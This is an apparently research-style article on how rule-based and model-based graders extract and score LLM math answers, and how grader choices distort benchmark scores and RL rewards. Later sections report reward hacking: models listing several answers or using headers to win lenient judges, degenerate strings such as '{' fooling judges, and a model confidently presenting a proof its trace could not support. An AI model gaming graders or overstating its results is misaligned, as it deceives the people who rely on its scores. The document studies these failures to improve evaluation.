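None of these figures estimates how often a model's reply contradicts its trace in normal use. To estimate that, a researcher would need to collect all the traces from a benchmark, including failed and unfinished ones, and mark the last answer the model commits to in each one. People would need to check a sample of the apparent mismatches, since an extraction error looks the same as a real mismatch. Splitting the results by difficulty would show whether the 0.5% figure also applies to hard problems.

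For commercial models with hidden traces, only the developer can compare the trace's conclusion with the stated answer. Anthropic's summary of its Opus 4.8 results describes the model's written reasoning as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". That assessment is about behavior in general and doesn't include how often the two answers differ.

A reply can also be more confident than its trace without changing the answer. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to prove an algebraic inequality that could not be proved. The model quickly identified that the problem was underspecified, tried a real proof anyway, and wrote several times that it was stuck. It then turned to a trivial version with the free variables set to zero and went through that approach 56 times. Finally, it confidently presented a wrong proof. Comparing the stated answers would miss this difference in confidence.

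### Two accurate graders can disagree

The triangle problem shows how the score depends on what the grader reads and which reference it uses:

| What the grader scores | Reference 24 (correct) | Reference 48 (mislabeled) |
|---|---|---|
| The boxed answer, 48 | Wrong | Right |
| The result of the working, 24 | Right | Wrong |

All four marks are correct given each grader's task. With the correct reference, the first grader measures what the user received, and the second measures whether the model could solve the problem. The first grader, using the mislabeled reference, rewarded 48 in training.

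The reference answer also determines whether a revision counts as good or bad. Each change from 24 to 48 is an error if the reference is 24, but a correction if it is 48. Mistakes in the answer key can therefore cause studies to misclassify changes of answer. If a benchmark's questions have leaked into training data along with a wrong key, a model could even gain points by repeating the memorized answer when its own working leads to a different one.

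Suppose a trace grader and a response grader use the same correct reference. Let *L* be the share of questions where the trace's answer is right and the reply's is wrong, and *G* the share where the reverse is true. Then

$$\text{trace score} - \text{response score} = L - G$$

while the two graders disagree on a share *L* + *G* of the questions. Take 1,000 questions with 30 mismatches. In 14 of them the reply loses the right answer, in 11 it gains one, and in 5 it replaces one wrong answer with another. The scores differ by only 0.3 points, but the graders disagree on 25 questions. Two similar averages can therefore hide many more mismatches than they suggest.

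Thrashing at a rate of 0.01% hardly affects a benchmark score. Even if every case ended in a wrong answer, the score would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a 500-question test would produce about one case every 20 runs. Quiet mismatches at a rate of a few percent could matter, especially when comparing models whose scores are a point or two apart.

When a model thrashes between answers, then stops without choosing one and returns an empty list, the trace may contain the right answer many times. A response grader should still mark the response wrong, because the user didn't receive that answer. A researcher who wants to know whether the model could solve the problem would need to record the trace's answer separately.

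## Which answer does a rule-based grader score?

A rule-based grader scores the text its search patterns match, and most published rules that allow for several matches take the last one. This works when a model corrects itself and then stops, but fails when the rejected answer comes last, the response breaks off, or the model leaves out the expected label. Changing the grader can move a score by tens of points, but most of the measured differences come from format and notation rather than revised answers.

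### One reply, several marks

The earlier reply about multiples of 3 and 5 corrects itself:

> The answer is 53. Actually, multiples of 15 are counted twice, so the answer is 47. (There are 6 such multiples.)

Another reply could give the right answer first and then explain a common mistake:

> The answer is 47. (Without the subtraction, the answer is 53.)

A person would read both as answering 47, which is correct. Simple extraction rules disagree:

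| Rule | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| First number after "answer is" | 53, wrong | 47, right |
| Last number after "answer is" | 47, right | 53, wrong |
| Last number anywhere | 6, wrong | 53, wrong |
| Any number after "answer is" | Right | Right |
| Only number after "answer is" | No answer | No answer |

No rule based on position alone scores both replies correctly. Accepting any match passes both, but it would also pass a reply that gives 47 and then changes it to 53, or one that lists every number from 40 to 60. The last rule returns "no answer", so someone has to decide whether that counts as wrong.

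### Removing the trace

Many graders first delete the reasoning trace. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEPAL*, describe an extractor that does this without changing the visible text. (SEPAL is a system in which three pairs of models each draft and revise an answer before a vote.)

If the grader searches the trace along with the reply, a last-match rule still picks the reply's answer whenever the reply has one in the expected format. Otherwise, the rule can pick an answer from the trace. For example, if a model switches back and forth between answers in its trace and then returns an empty list, the grader would score the last number in the trace.

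*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tests whether models can tell why they are uncertain. Its grader instead takes the last boxed answer in the raw output, because the reasoning before it may contain others.

Deleting the trace also requires knowing where it ends. If a model reasons in its reply with thinking switched off, there is no separate trace to delete. In Gan and colleagues' example, the model wrote the end-of-reasoning marker twice. Code that cuts at the first marker keeps the "Wait" and "Alternatively" passages in the reply, while code that cuts at the last marker removes them.

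### Choosing among several matches

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) take the last boxed expression, noting that a response may contain several boxes, for example when the model revises its answer. NVIDIA's *equivalence match*, a documentation page for its NeMo Gym toolkit, recommends the same rule to developers: "Use the last final-answer marker so intermediate reasoning does not win."

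Training code uses this rule too. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* includes a function that returns only the last box. NVIDIA adapted the file from verl, another training library, and it also has a copyright notice from EleutherAI, which maintains a popular evaluation suite. Developers evidently copy these rules between projects, so one choice can affect many scores and rewards.

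Some graders score the first match instead. According to an unofficial guide on SkillsMP, a site that collects instructions for AI agents, the original code for GSM8K returns the first number that follows a `####` marker. This works for the reference solutions, but if a model marks 53 and later marks 47, the code returns 53.

Splitting the text at a phrase can hide a choice between the first and last answers. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, prompt models to write "The final answer is:" and split the output there. If the phrase occurs twice, the split gives three pieces. The second begins with the first answer and the third with the last, so the score depends on which piece the code keeps. They also count how often answers flip between rounds of revision, and an extraction error in one round would look like a flip.

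*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) combines both directions. Its rule keeps the last three non-empty lines, splits them at phrases such as "answer is", and takes the first match in the last block. In the reply that goes from 53 to 47, the last block is "47. (There are 6 such multiples.)", so the rule takes 47. It also takes 47 from "The answer is 47, not 53", where taking the last number would give 53. It still fails on the reply that ends by explaining the mistake.

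Several graders rank their patterns, so a strong marker can beat a weak one that comes later. If a response gives "`####` 53" and then "Wait, the answer is 47", a grader that ranks `####` higher scores 53 despite the correction. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by favoring final-answer markers near the end of the response. They take the last match from the highest-ranked group of patterns that matches anything.

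A box does not always contain an answer. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation for a mathematics grader, has an example in which the question uses boxes as notation for the number of divisors. The solution has boxes around 11, 20, 11, 20 and 12, in that order, then gives 6 as the answer, with a note that the 6 is unboxed to avoid confusion. A last-box rule would return 12, but this grader looks near the word "answer" and returns 6.

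### When the expected marker is missing

If no marker matches, most graders try looser patterns, and the final fallback is often the last number in the response. For GSM8K, the open-source training toolkit XTuner offers a strict rule that requires `####` before the number and a flexible rule that takes the last number.

How much this matters depends on the model. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, asked models to write their GSM8K answers after `####` and recorded which pattern the grader ended up using:

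| Model | `####` | Box | "The answer is" | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B | 99.9% | under 0.1% | none | under 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9% | 14.7% | none | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | under 0.1% | 22.0% | 76.3% |

For Llama, the grader used its weakest pattern to mark three quarters of the answers. It marked 76.5% of those answers correct, compared with 83.4% of answers that followed "the answer is". Some of that difference may come from the grader picking the wrong number, such as the 6 in the first reply, but Llama may also have used the phrase more often on easy questions. If extraction errors explained the whole gap, they would have lowered Llama's overall accuracy by about 5 points.

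Samanta and colleagues relied on fallbacks when they asked models to find the first wrong step in their own reasoning and put its number in a box. Only 47.4% of the 18,655 outputs parsed cleanly. For the rest, the code used the last integer in the response, and it treated any number beyond the end of the trace as the last step. If an explanation named step 4 but ended with "3 × 5 = 15", the code would pick up the 15 and could send the model back to the wrong step. Samanta and colleagues found that including these cases made little difference to their main results.

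A low rate of extraction failures doesn't show that extraction is accurate, because a fallback that always finds a number never fails, even if the number is wrong. In *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026) record wrong answers separately from responses with no usable answer, which is good practice. One model they tested, Phi3:3.8b, scored 28.9% on calculus but only 2.5% on eighth-grade mathematics. They attribute its low scores to wrong answers because few extractions failed, though they warn that the prompt format may have had an effect. The much lower score on the easier subject seems to call for a closer look, since a wrongly extracted number would also count as a wrong answer. Reading a sample of the responses would show whether the extractor had picked the wrong numbers.

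A fallback rule can also reject ambiguous matches. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Memes in LLMs*, normally take the last match after the word "Answer", but one of their fallbacks accepts a match only if it is the only one. This misses some answers but avoids choosing between a revised answer and the one it replaced.

### Comparing the answer with the reference

The grader converts the extracted answer to a standard form and compares it with the reference. Comparing text is stricter than comparing values. Suppose the reference is 1/2 and a model writes 1/2, then restates it as 0.5. Under a last-match rule with text comparison, the answer goes from right to wrong although its value hasn't changed. A study that counts transitions this way would record this as answer loss.

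In Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used grader for mathematics, extraction and comparison affect each other. The grader applies its extraction patterns from the most specific to the most general, tries later matches first, and returns the first match it can convert into a mathematical expression. If the last match doesn't convert, an earlier one can take its place. For example, if a model boxes 53 and then corrects it to "forty-seven", the grader may return 53.

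Multiple boxes are also a problem because some questions have several answers, and a model may box each one separately. Hugging Face's *Releases* lists changes to how Math-Verify joins or handles multiple boxes in versions 0.7.0 and 0.8.0. If a grader joined a rejected 53 with a final 47, the combined answer would not match the reference. Two versions of the library could therefore mark the same response differently.

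### The same outputs under different graders

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the grader can matter by scoring identical outputs from two Qwen3 models in three ways. The models were told to end with a line starting with "Answer:", but they have learned to put their answers in a box and often leave out that line.

Grader A looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and compares text. Grader B does the same but looks for a boxed answer if "Answer:" is missing. Grader C is Math-Verify, which compares mathematical values.

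| Model and benchmark | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

The choice of grader changes Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score by 77.8 points. It also changes which model scores higher. On MATH-500, the larger model leads by 16.5 points with Grader A but trails by 6.4 with Grader B and 1.8 with Grader C. On AIME 2024, the larger model trails with Grader A and leads with the other two.

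The choice of grader can reverse the apparent effect of training. In the post, after Qwen3-8B was trained to write shorter responses, its MATH-500 score rose by 66.4 points with Grader A and 7.6 with Grader B, but fell by 3.4 with Grader C. The trained model used plainer notation, which helped it under text comparison. It also wrote more answers on the "Answer:" line without a box, and Math-Verify missed many of those that weren't numbers.

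A fourth rule-based grader adds a second pass that reads the "Answer:" line, and accepts a response if either pass finds a match. The second pass raised the trained model's score by 3.2 points and the untrained models' scores by at most 0.7, so the apparent loss from training shrinks to less than a point. But this grader would also accept a response that boxes 47 and then ends with "Answer: 53" if either number is correct.

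Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* describes similar failures on a public leaderboard. The old grader found no answer in "So it's 1/9", or in a sentence ending with a boxed 5 and the word "cars". In a comparison Hugging Face published alongside Math-Verify, the leaderboard's type of grader gave a score of 0.0802, one from the Qwen project gave 0.1288, and Math-Verify gave 0.1328. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the grader is more accurate, because an overly lenient grader would also give higher scores. Checking the marks on a sample of responses by hand would provide better evidence.

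Even a single benchmark can be scored under different rules. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, the suite behind that leaderboard, has several versions of GSM8K, the test from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). One of them follows Meta's settings for its Llama models. The harness's results table has columns for the task version and the filter, its term for an extraction rule. In the forum post *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user of the latest code reports that they could not match a model's published numbers.

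Ren and colleagues' records would make such problems easier to trace, because every results file names the version of the extractor that produced it. When they found that their rule for yes-or-no questions was too narrow, they corrected it for all the methods they were comparing and rescored the saved responses.

### Scoring the first answer or the last

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of scoring the last match instead of the first. By the gain formula, that choice changes the score by the corrections minus the losses, which is 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B's traces in Kang and colleagues' survey.

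Ren and colleagues compared their system's decisions before any feedback with those after four rounds of revision. On average, 7.79% of the answers went from wrong to right and 4.07% went from right to wrong. These changes partly cancelled out, as in the comparison of trace and response graders, so accuracy rose by only 3.72 points although 11.86% of the marks changed. The revisions came in separate responses, so the percentages don't estimate how often models revise within one reply.

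Comparisons between models are most distorted when only one of them revises its answers within a reply. Suppose two models both end with the right answer 80% of the time, but one gives a single answer per reply and the other revises at the rates above. A first-match grader would score the first model at 80% and the second at about 76%, even though their final answers are equally accurate.

In training, the individual marks matter more than the net change because each response gets its own reward. A first-match verifier gives no reward to a reply that corrects 53 to 47 and full reward to one that changes 47 to 53. RL would then improve first answers without rewarding corrections. A last-number verifier would fail a correct reply that ends with "(There are 6 such multiples.)", so training would favor replies that end with the answer.

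*Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) cuts a trace at intermediate points, has the model finish from each one, and takes the most frequent result instead of the first or last answer. This result was at least as accurate as the answer at the end of the original trace. But the method requires many extra completions, and it measures what the model can do with them rather than whether the original reply was right.

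### Responses that break off

A response that reaches its length limit may contain only a provisional answer. If the first reply stopped after "The answer is 53. Actually, multiples of 15 are", both the first-match and the last-match rule would score 53, and the reply would get the same mark as one with no answer. If it reached 47 and was cut off during a check, it would get full credit, although the model might have gone on to change its answer.

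*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) includes instructions for a language-model grader. If the response ends before reaching an answer, the grader must return none, and the evaluator may label the case "reasoning cutoff before answer". This rule is clear when the text contains no answer, but less clear for the truncated reply above, which does state one. A rule-based grader could avoid the problem by recording why generation stopped and reporting truncated responses separately. Similarly, Ren and colleagues accept only correct and complete responses when selecting training examples.

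Searching only the end of a response can have the same effect as truncation. XTuner's GSM8K code searches only the last 300 characters, because pattern matching on long text can be slow. According to a comment in the code, this is a safe approximation of 300 tokens, but 300 tokens of English are usually more than 1,000 characters. A model that gives its answer and then writes a long check without repeating the answer would get no credit.

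A length limit can also distort comparisons between methods. Samanta and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens for an ordinary solution. When the model worked in steps, they allowed up to 100 steps and limited the tokens for each one separately. On AIME problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 24% with ordinary solutions and 65% with steps, before any correction. Working in steps may have helped the model reason, but some ordinary solutions may have run out of tokens before the model wrote a boxed answer. Counting the truncated responses would show how much of the gap this explains.

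Powers and colleagues ran into the problem with Qwen3:4b, which could use much of its token budget thinking before it wrote the required answer marker. They turned thinking off, which gave them answers to grade but meant they were testing a different mode of the model.

Another option is to force an answer at the cutoff. In one experiment, Qian and He cut the reasoning at a set length, added "Final answer:" and the opening of a box, and let the model fill it in. This nearly always produced a usable answer. The large exception was Tülu-3-8B on recent competition problems, where 59% of answers were unusable after 256 tokens of reasoning, 11% after 1,024, and 0.5% after 2,048. Forced answers can also be guesses, so their accuracy isn't comparable with that of finished responses.

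### Answer fields and submission steps

A developer can also require the model to put its answer in a designated place. EvalScope, another evaluation suite, expects GSM8K answers in a box. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, TorchRL, reads the answer from a pair of tags. By default, a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer inside valid tags earns 0.1, and everything else earns 0. Answers the model rejects outside the tags don't affect the reward, so the first reply could discuss 53 as long as it put only 47 between the tags.

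This works only if models put their answers in the field. Under TorchRL's defaults, a right answer outside the tags earns less than a wrong one inside them. This scoring teaches the format during training, but in an evaluation it would mix format errors with mathematical ones. In Qian and He's MATH results, 27.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers lacked the required box, and these made up just over half of the answers marked wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, only 2.6% lacked a box.

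A model can also fill in a field twice. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) has models solve several problems in one response, with a labeled box for each answer. Its code takes the first labeled box for each problem, so a correction in a second box has no effect. If the labels are missing, the code matches boxes to problems in order. Suppose a model writes unlabeled boxes with 53 and then 47 for the first problem, and 12 for the second, and the correct answers are 47 and 12. The code assigns 53 to the first problem and 47 to the second, and marks both wrong.

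A separate submission step avoids this if the system accepts only one submission. The model calls a tool with its answer, and the grader scores what the tool received. Coding benchmarks already work much like this, because the grader tests the state of the program when the agent stops and ignores what the agent wrote about earlier patches. A response that runs out of tokens before submitting counts as having no answer, even if its text contains several. A model can still submit an answer different from the one it derived, as in the triangle problem.

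## Do model-based graders handle a changed answer better?

Model-based graders probably handle a changed answer better. A language model that reads a whole reply can recognize that "Actually, the answer is 47" replaces an earlier 53, and that a closing remark about 53 doesn't replace 47. A rule based only on position can't get both right. Model-based graders make far fewer mistakes than rule-based ones on mathematics, but published scores don't show how much of that advantage comes from changed answers. Even a rare mistake can matter when the grader supplies a training reward, because the model being trained may learn to write replies that trigger it.

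### Two ways to use a model

In one design, a model extracts the answer and a separate step compares it with the reference, as in Kang and colleagues' survey. The extracting model doesn't need to see the reference, so the reference can't bias it toward a correct answer already rejected in the reply. People can also check what it extracted. But if it extracts the wrong answer, the comparison can't correct the mistake.

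A model-based grader takes the question, the reference answer and the whole reply as input, then outputs a verdict. It has the whole reply, so it can use the context to follow a correction. But it also has the reference answer, so it may accept a reply just because the matching number appears somewhere in it. A verdict alone doesn't show which answer the model scored.

Some evaluators combine rules with a model-based judge. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the judge is given the predicted answer but not the reasoning trace, "to avoid potential biases". *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a two-stage grader that first compares the boxed answer with the reference answer as text and calls a judge only if there is no box or the texts differ. The judge can accept right answers that the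 text comparison rejected, but it never reviews the ones the comparison accepted. If the reference answer is 47 and a reply boxes 47 but then switches to 53 in plain text, the grader marks the reply correct without calling the judge.

A judge can also give a response several marks. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) had a judge mark separately whether the final answer was right, whether the reasoning was right, and whether the answer followed from the reasoning. For the triangle problem, the judge would mark the algebra as correct, the answer as wrong, and the two as mismatched. When 38 models were asked to explain their work on 60 graduate economics problems, the final answer was right in 62.2% of responses and followed from the reasoning in 85.9%. The other 14.1% may overstate mismatches, since about 7% of the responses contained no explanation. A second judge agreed with the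 first on 97.6% of a sample of 2,750 responses, although both could make the same mistake.

### An instruction for several answers

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 14 models to judge whole responses. When a response contains several answers, their prompt requires the grader to "evaluate whether later answers modify or correct earlier ones" and, if they do, to compare the final answer with the reference. If the final answer is unclear, the response counts as incorrect.

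This rule handles the reply that goes from 53 to 47. It should also handle the reply that ends by explaining a common mistake, because the 53 there isn't a correction. But the rule doesn't specify which answer to score when a later one isn't a correction, so a grader that takes "final" to mean "last" could still pick 53.

The training set has 43,204 examples, built from 15 models' responses to questions from 17 datasets. GPT-4o labeled every response twice, with different prompts. People checked the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels disagreed. They also checked every response in the test sets. Their guidelines were to use a later derived answer over an initial one, and to mark a response incorrect if it kept changing its answer without settling on one.

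Chen and colleagues also varied the training examples, for instance by rewriting answers in equivalent notation and rephrasing the sentence that states the answer. This variation trains a grader to handle different formats, but it doesn't add examples in which the answer changes.

The table shows results for mathematics problems. F1 falls when a grader rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones, so a grader can't get a high F1 by rejecting nearly everything.

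| Grader | Accuracy, test set | Accuracy, new dataset | F1, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 28.3% | 18.5% | 7.0% |
| OpenCompass | 84.7% | 84.4% | 47.2% |
| Math-Verify | 86.7% | 87.7% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 94.8% | 87.9% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.6% | 91.9% | 80.0% |
| xVerify, 14 billion parameters | 96.2% | 95.7% | 90.2% |

The first three graders are rule-based. The F1 column matters because most responses to the new dataset seem to have been wrong. UltraEval, another rule-based grader, had an accuracy of 78.4% on that dataset but an F1 of 13.6%, so it must have missed most of the right answers.

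Chen and colleagues break down the errors by question type but not by cause, so it is unclear whether the grader had trouble with changed answers, notation or something else. On the new datasets, the 14-billion-parameter grader was wrong on 4.3% of mathematics responses, 4.4% of multiple-choice ones and 1.3% of classification ones. Since notation and missing markers caused most of the differences between rule-based graders, they probably account for much of xVerify's lead too. GPT-4o's labeling prompt also contained the same rule for handling several answers, so the scores partly measure agreement with that rule.

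### A benchmark of disputed cases

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, looked for responses that are hard to grade. They collected 1,325,293 responses from more than 50 models, had three sizes of Qwen2.5 judge each one, and dropped those on which all three agreed. They then had DeepSeek-V3 judge the rest under several prompts and put the cases it judged consistently into a pool of training data. After removing duplicates and unsuitable questions, they had people label about 5,000 of the remaining cases and kept 2,817, which make up VerifierBench.

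It contains 1,092 correct responses, 1,526 incorrect ones and 199 labeled "invalid". The "invalid" label covers responses that break off, repeat endlessly or refuse to answer, as well as questions with faulty text or a faulty reference answer. This label keeps evaluators from counting a faulty question as a model's mistake, but it doesn't distinguish faults in the response from faults in the question.

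The next table gives accuracy averaged over four subject areas. In the first column, invalid responses count as incorrect. In the second, the grader has to tell all three labels apart.

| Grader | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| xVerify, 8 billion parameters | 80.8% | not tested |
| CompassVerifier, 3 billion | 85.0% | 83.7% |
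| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | 90.8% | 89.4% |

These figures don't measure everyday error rates, since VerifierBench keeps only about one response in 470, chosen because graders disagreed about it. GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 96.4% of xVerify's full test set but only 76.4% of VerifierBench. This selection especially lowers the Qwen2.5 models' scores, because at least one of them had to be wrong on nearly every item. CompassVerifier has an advantage because its training data came from the same pipeline as the benchmark.

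Counting all the discarded responses as correctly graded wouldn't give the everyday rate either, because three models from one family can agree on a wrong verdict.

### What the error patterns cover

The annotators wrote down their reasons, and Liu and colleagues grouped these into more than 30 patterns that also guided the training of CompassVerifier. Several of the patterns concern changed or uncertain answers, and the table compares them with the guidelines for xVerify's annotators.

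| Response | xVerify's guidelines | CompassVerifier's patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, then the right one | Correct | Correct |
| Right answer, then a wrong one | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Much doubt, but the right choice at the end | Correct | Correct |
| No clear answer at the end | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Clear right answer, then cut off during a check | Correct | Probably invalid |

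The reply in the last row, which reaches 47 and runs out of tokens while checking it, would pass with xVerify and fail with CompassVerifier. Under CompassVerifier's prompt, a reply should be labeled invalid if its last sentence breaks off, while xVerify's annotators ignored an unfinished check if a clear answer came before it. Switching graders could therefore change a model's score even if neither grader makes an error.

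The patterns come from cases that other graders had disputed, so changed answers evidently cause trouble for model-based graders. But Liu and colleagues give no counts or scores for individual patterns. If replies that abandon a right answer are rare in the benchmark, a grader could misgrade most of them and still score 90% overall.

### Newer graders

General models have since caught up with CompassVerifier. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) report that GPT-5.4-Mini scores 90.8% on VerifierBench with the benchmark's own prompt, the same as the largest CompassVerifier. Their system adds code that decides clear-cut cases before they reach the model, which raises the score to 93.1%. SCI-Verifier, a trained grader with 8 billion parameters, scores 93.0%.

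Zhao and colleagues built the code from recurring mistakes on 5,000 other examples. Each rule can return correct, incorrect or no decision. If a reply gives conflicting final values, the rule must leave the decision to the model. It also must not accept a reply that contains a right intermediate result but a different final answer. When they removed one group of rules at a time, accuracy over four benchmarks fell most without the group for invalid or conflicting outputs. That drop was only 0.43 points, and the group also covers empty and broken replies, so the result is weak evidence about revised answers.

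These benchmarks may be near their limit. Of 80 remaining disagreements that Zhao and colleagues read, 53 involved ambiguity or annotation problems. Small differences between the top graders are therefore weak evidence of which one handles difficult replies better.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, report error rates for answers that were not selected for being disputed. They compared graders' marks on 998 short factual answers with human labels, weighted to represent the whole set. A judge using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected about 20% of the right ones. Many of the rejected answers were true but missing from the reference list, which is less of a problem in mathematics.

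### A direct test

To find out how an abandoned answer affects a verdict, an experimenter could keep the final answer fixed and change only what comes before it. With 47 as the reference, six short replies would cover the main cases:

| Earlier answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | "It's 47." | "It's 53." |
| Wrong | "It's 48. Actually, it's 47." | "It's 48. Actually, it's 53." |
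| Right | "It's 47. Yes, it's 47." | "It's 47. Actually, it's 53." |

In the middle column, the grader should accept all three. If it accepts the second less often than the first, it is penalizing a corrected mistake. In the right-hand column, it should reject all three. If it accepts the last more often than the first, it is crediting an answer the model gave up.

The experiment would need many questions and longer replies in a model's own style. It would also need a version with neutral text in place of the earlier answer, since length alone may affect a judge. A fourth row could put the rejected answer last, as in the reply that ends by explaining a common mistake. Testing an extracting model on the same replies would show whether hiding the reference helps.

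Even a sizable bias would hardly change most benchmark scores. Suppose a judge accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers but 7% of those that follow an abandoned right answer. If 4% of replies abandon a right answer for a wrong one, the bias raises the model's score by only 0.2 points.

### When the verdict is a reward

The same bias could have a larger effect in training, because each verdict changes what the model writes later. Training loses a useful example when the grader wrongly rejects an answer and reinforces a mistake when the grader wrongly accepts one.

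Liu and colleagues used several graders as the only source of reward while training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems:

| Source of reward | Accuracy on VerifierBench | AIME 2024 after training | MATH-500 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 2.7% | 34.1% |
| Math-Verify | 59.9% | 8.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 19.6% | 81.6% |
| CompassVerifier, 7 billion | 87.5% | 21.2% | 82.2% |
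| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | 90.8% | 21.2% | 83.3% |

Model-based graders gave much better results than Math-Verify, but the training problems favored them because Liu and colleagues had removed every problem with an integer answer, leaving those whose answers are hardest to compare by rule. Math-Verify's benchmark score comes from Zhao and colleagues.

Qwen2.5-32B was nearly as useful as the trained graders, despite scoring 27 points below the larger of the two on VerifierBench. Most responses in training are presumably easy to grade, so accuracy on disputed cases seems to be a poor predictor of how well a grader works as a reward.

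Researchers disagree about how much grader errors matter in training, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes findings on both sides. With up to 20% random noise in the verdicts, results stayed within a point of those from training without noise. Another analysis found that noise slows learning but leads to the same result, as long as the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The paper also describes findings that systematic errors make training stall or collapse, and that RL amplifies exploits that were rare at the start.

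These findings may be compatible. Random errors favor no particular kind of reply, so they largely cancel out over many responses. But if a judge regularly accepts replies that contain an abandoned right answer, the model can learn to write such replies. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that reward can then rise while correctness falls. In its language-model experiment, independently checking some responses and using the resulting labels to correct the training signal reversed the trend.

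### Listing answers to win credit

A model could exploit a lenient judge by giving several answers. Suppose it thinks three answers have a 40%, 30% and 20% chance of being right. Giving only the most likely answer would score 0.4 on average. A list of all three would contain the right answer 90% of the time, so listing would score higher if the judge accepted more than 44% of the lists that contain the right answer. The model could also write the list as a series of corrections, which would look like honest revision.

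A related exploit has appeared in tasks where a model must infer a general rule from labeled examples. After RL, models sometimes list a label for each example instead of stating a rule, and a verifier that checks only the labels accepts the list. The list contains many small answers rather than rival answers to one question, but it earns credit in a similar way, by covering the cases the verifier checks.

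Evaluators can keep models from getting credit for listing several answers by telling the grader how to treat such lists. Under xVerify's rule, a list with no clear final answer is incorrect. The judge prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) specifically addresses replies that give several different answers to a question with only one. On single-answer questions, the judge agreed with a human annotator 98% of the time.

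Partial credit is riskier when the grade is used as a reward. Feng and colleagues give a reply that lists several candidate answers a base score of 0.25. This is reasonable for evaluation, but as a reward it would favor lists whenever the model's best answer had less than a 25% chance of being right, assuming that wrong answers earn nothing.

Some training methods call for several answers. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) has the model write a set number of answers in numbered blocks. The grader ignores any extra blocks, and during training it removes duplicates before calculating the reward. Otherwise, a method that adds up the scores would reward a model for repeating one good answer.

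*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes another case, in which a model learned to write headers, bullet points and "Key context:" sections that led a GPT-4o judge to accept wrong answers. The developers replaced the judge with a simpler one and didn't see the behavior again.

Making a judge stricter can also have drawbacks. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), the judges had no reference answer. Making one judge stricter cut a model's wrong answers from 31% to 2%, but the models also learned to withhold answers they knew. At one strict setting, they withheld 20 to 44 known answers per 100 new questions. A judge that treated a reply as unclear whenever it contained a second answer could similarly teach a model to stop correcting itself in its replies.

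### Which mistakes a model learns to exploit

Some graders accept replies that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten nearly empty replies. GPT-4o accepted punctuation such as a colon up to 35% of the time, and a grader called General Verifier accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of MATH problems. Graders retrained to reject such replies accepted almost none.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of these weaknesses a model would find during training. They studied 14 patterns, 13 of them from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). The patterns include a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim to be correct. All 14 are degenerate strings, not changed answers, and the detectors exclude any response with a boxed answer or real mathematical work.

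A model can be rewarded for a pattern only if it writes the pattern and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates by the number of responses in a training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{model writes it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

They used 256 responses per step, so a pattern that the model writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that the model writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the model should exploit the first pattern sooner.

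They tested this in 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. In 12 runs, the model learned to exploit at least one pattern. The first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs. The more accurate of two related judges was also easier to exploit, because it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. The model did not exploit xVerify in any run, and xVerify accepted each of the strings on at most 0.4% of problems.

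The original model almost never produced these patterns, with 19 cases in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them through fine-tuning first. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which weakness a model will exploit than of whether an ordinary model will exploit one at all.

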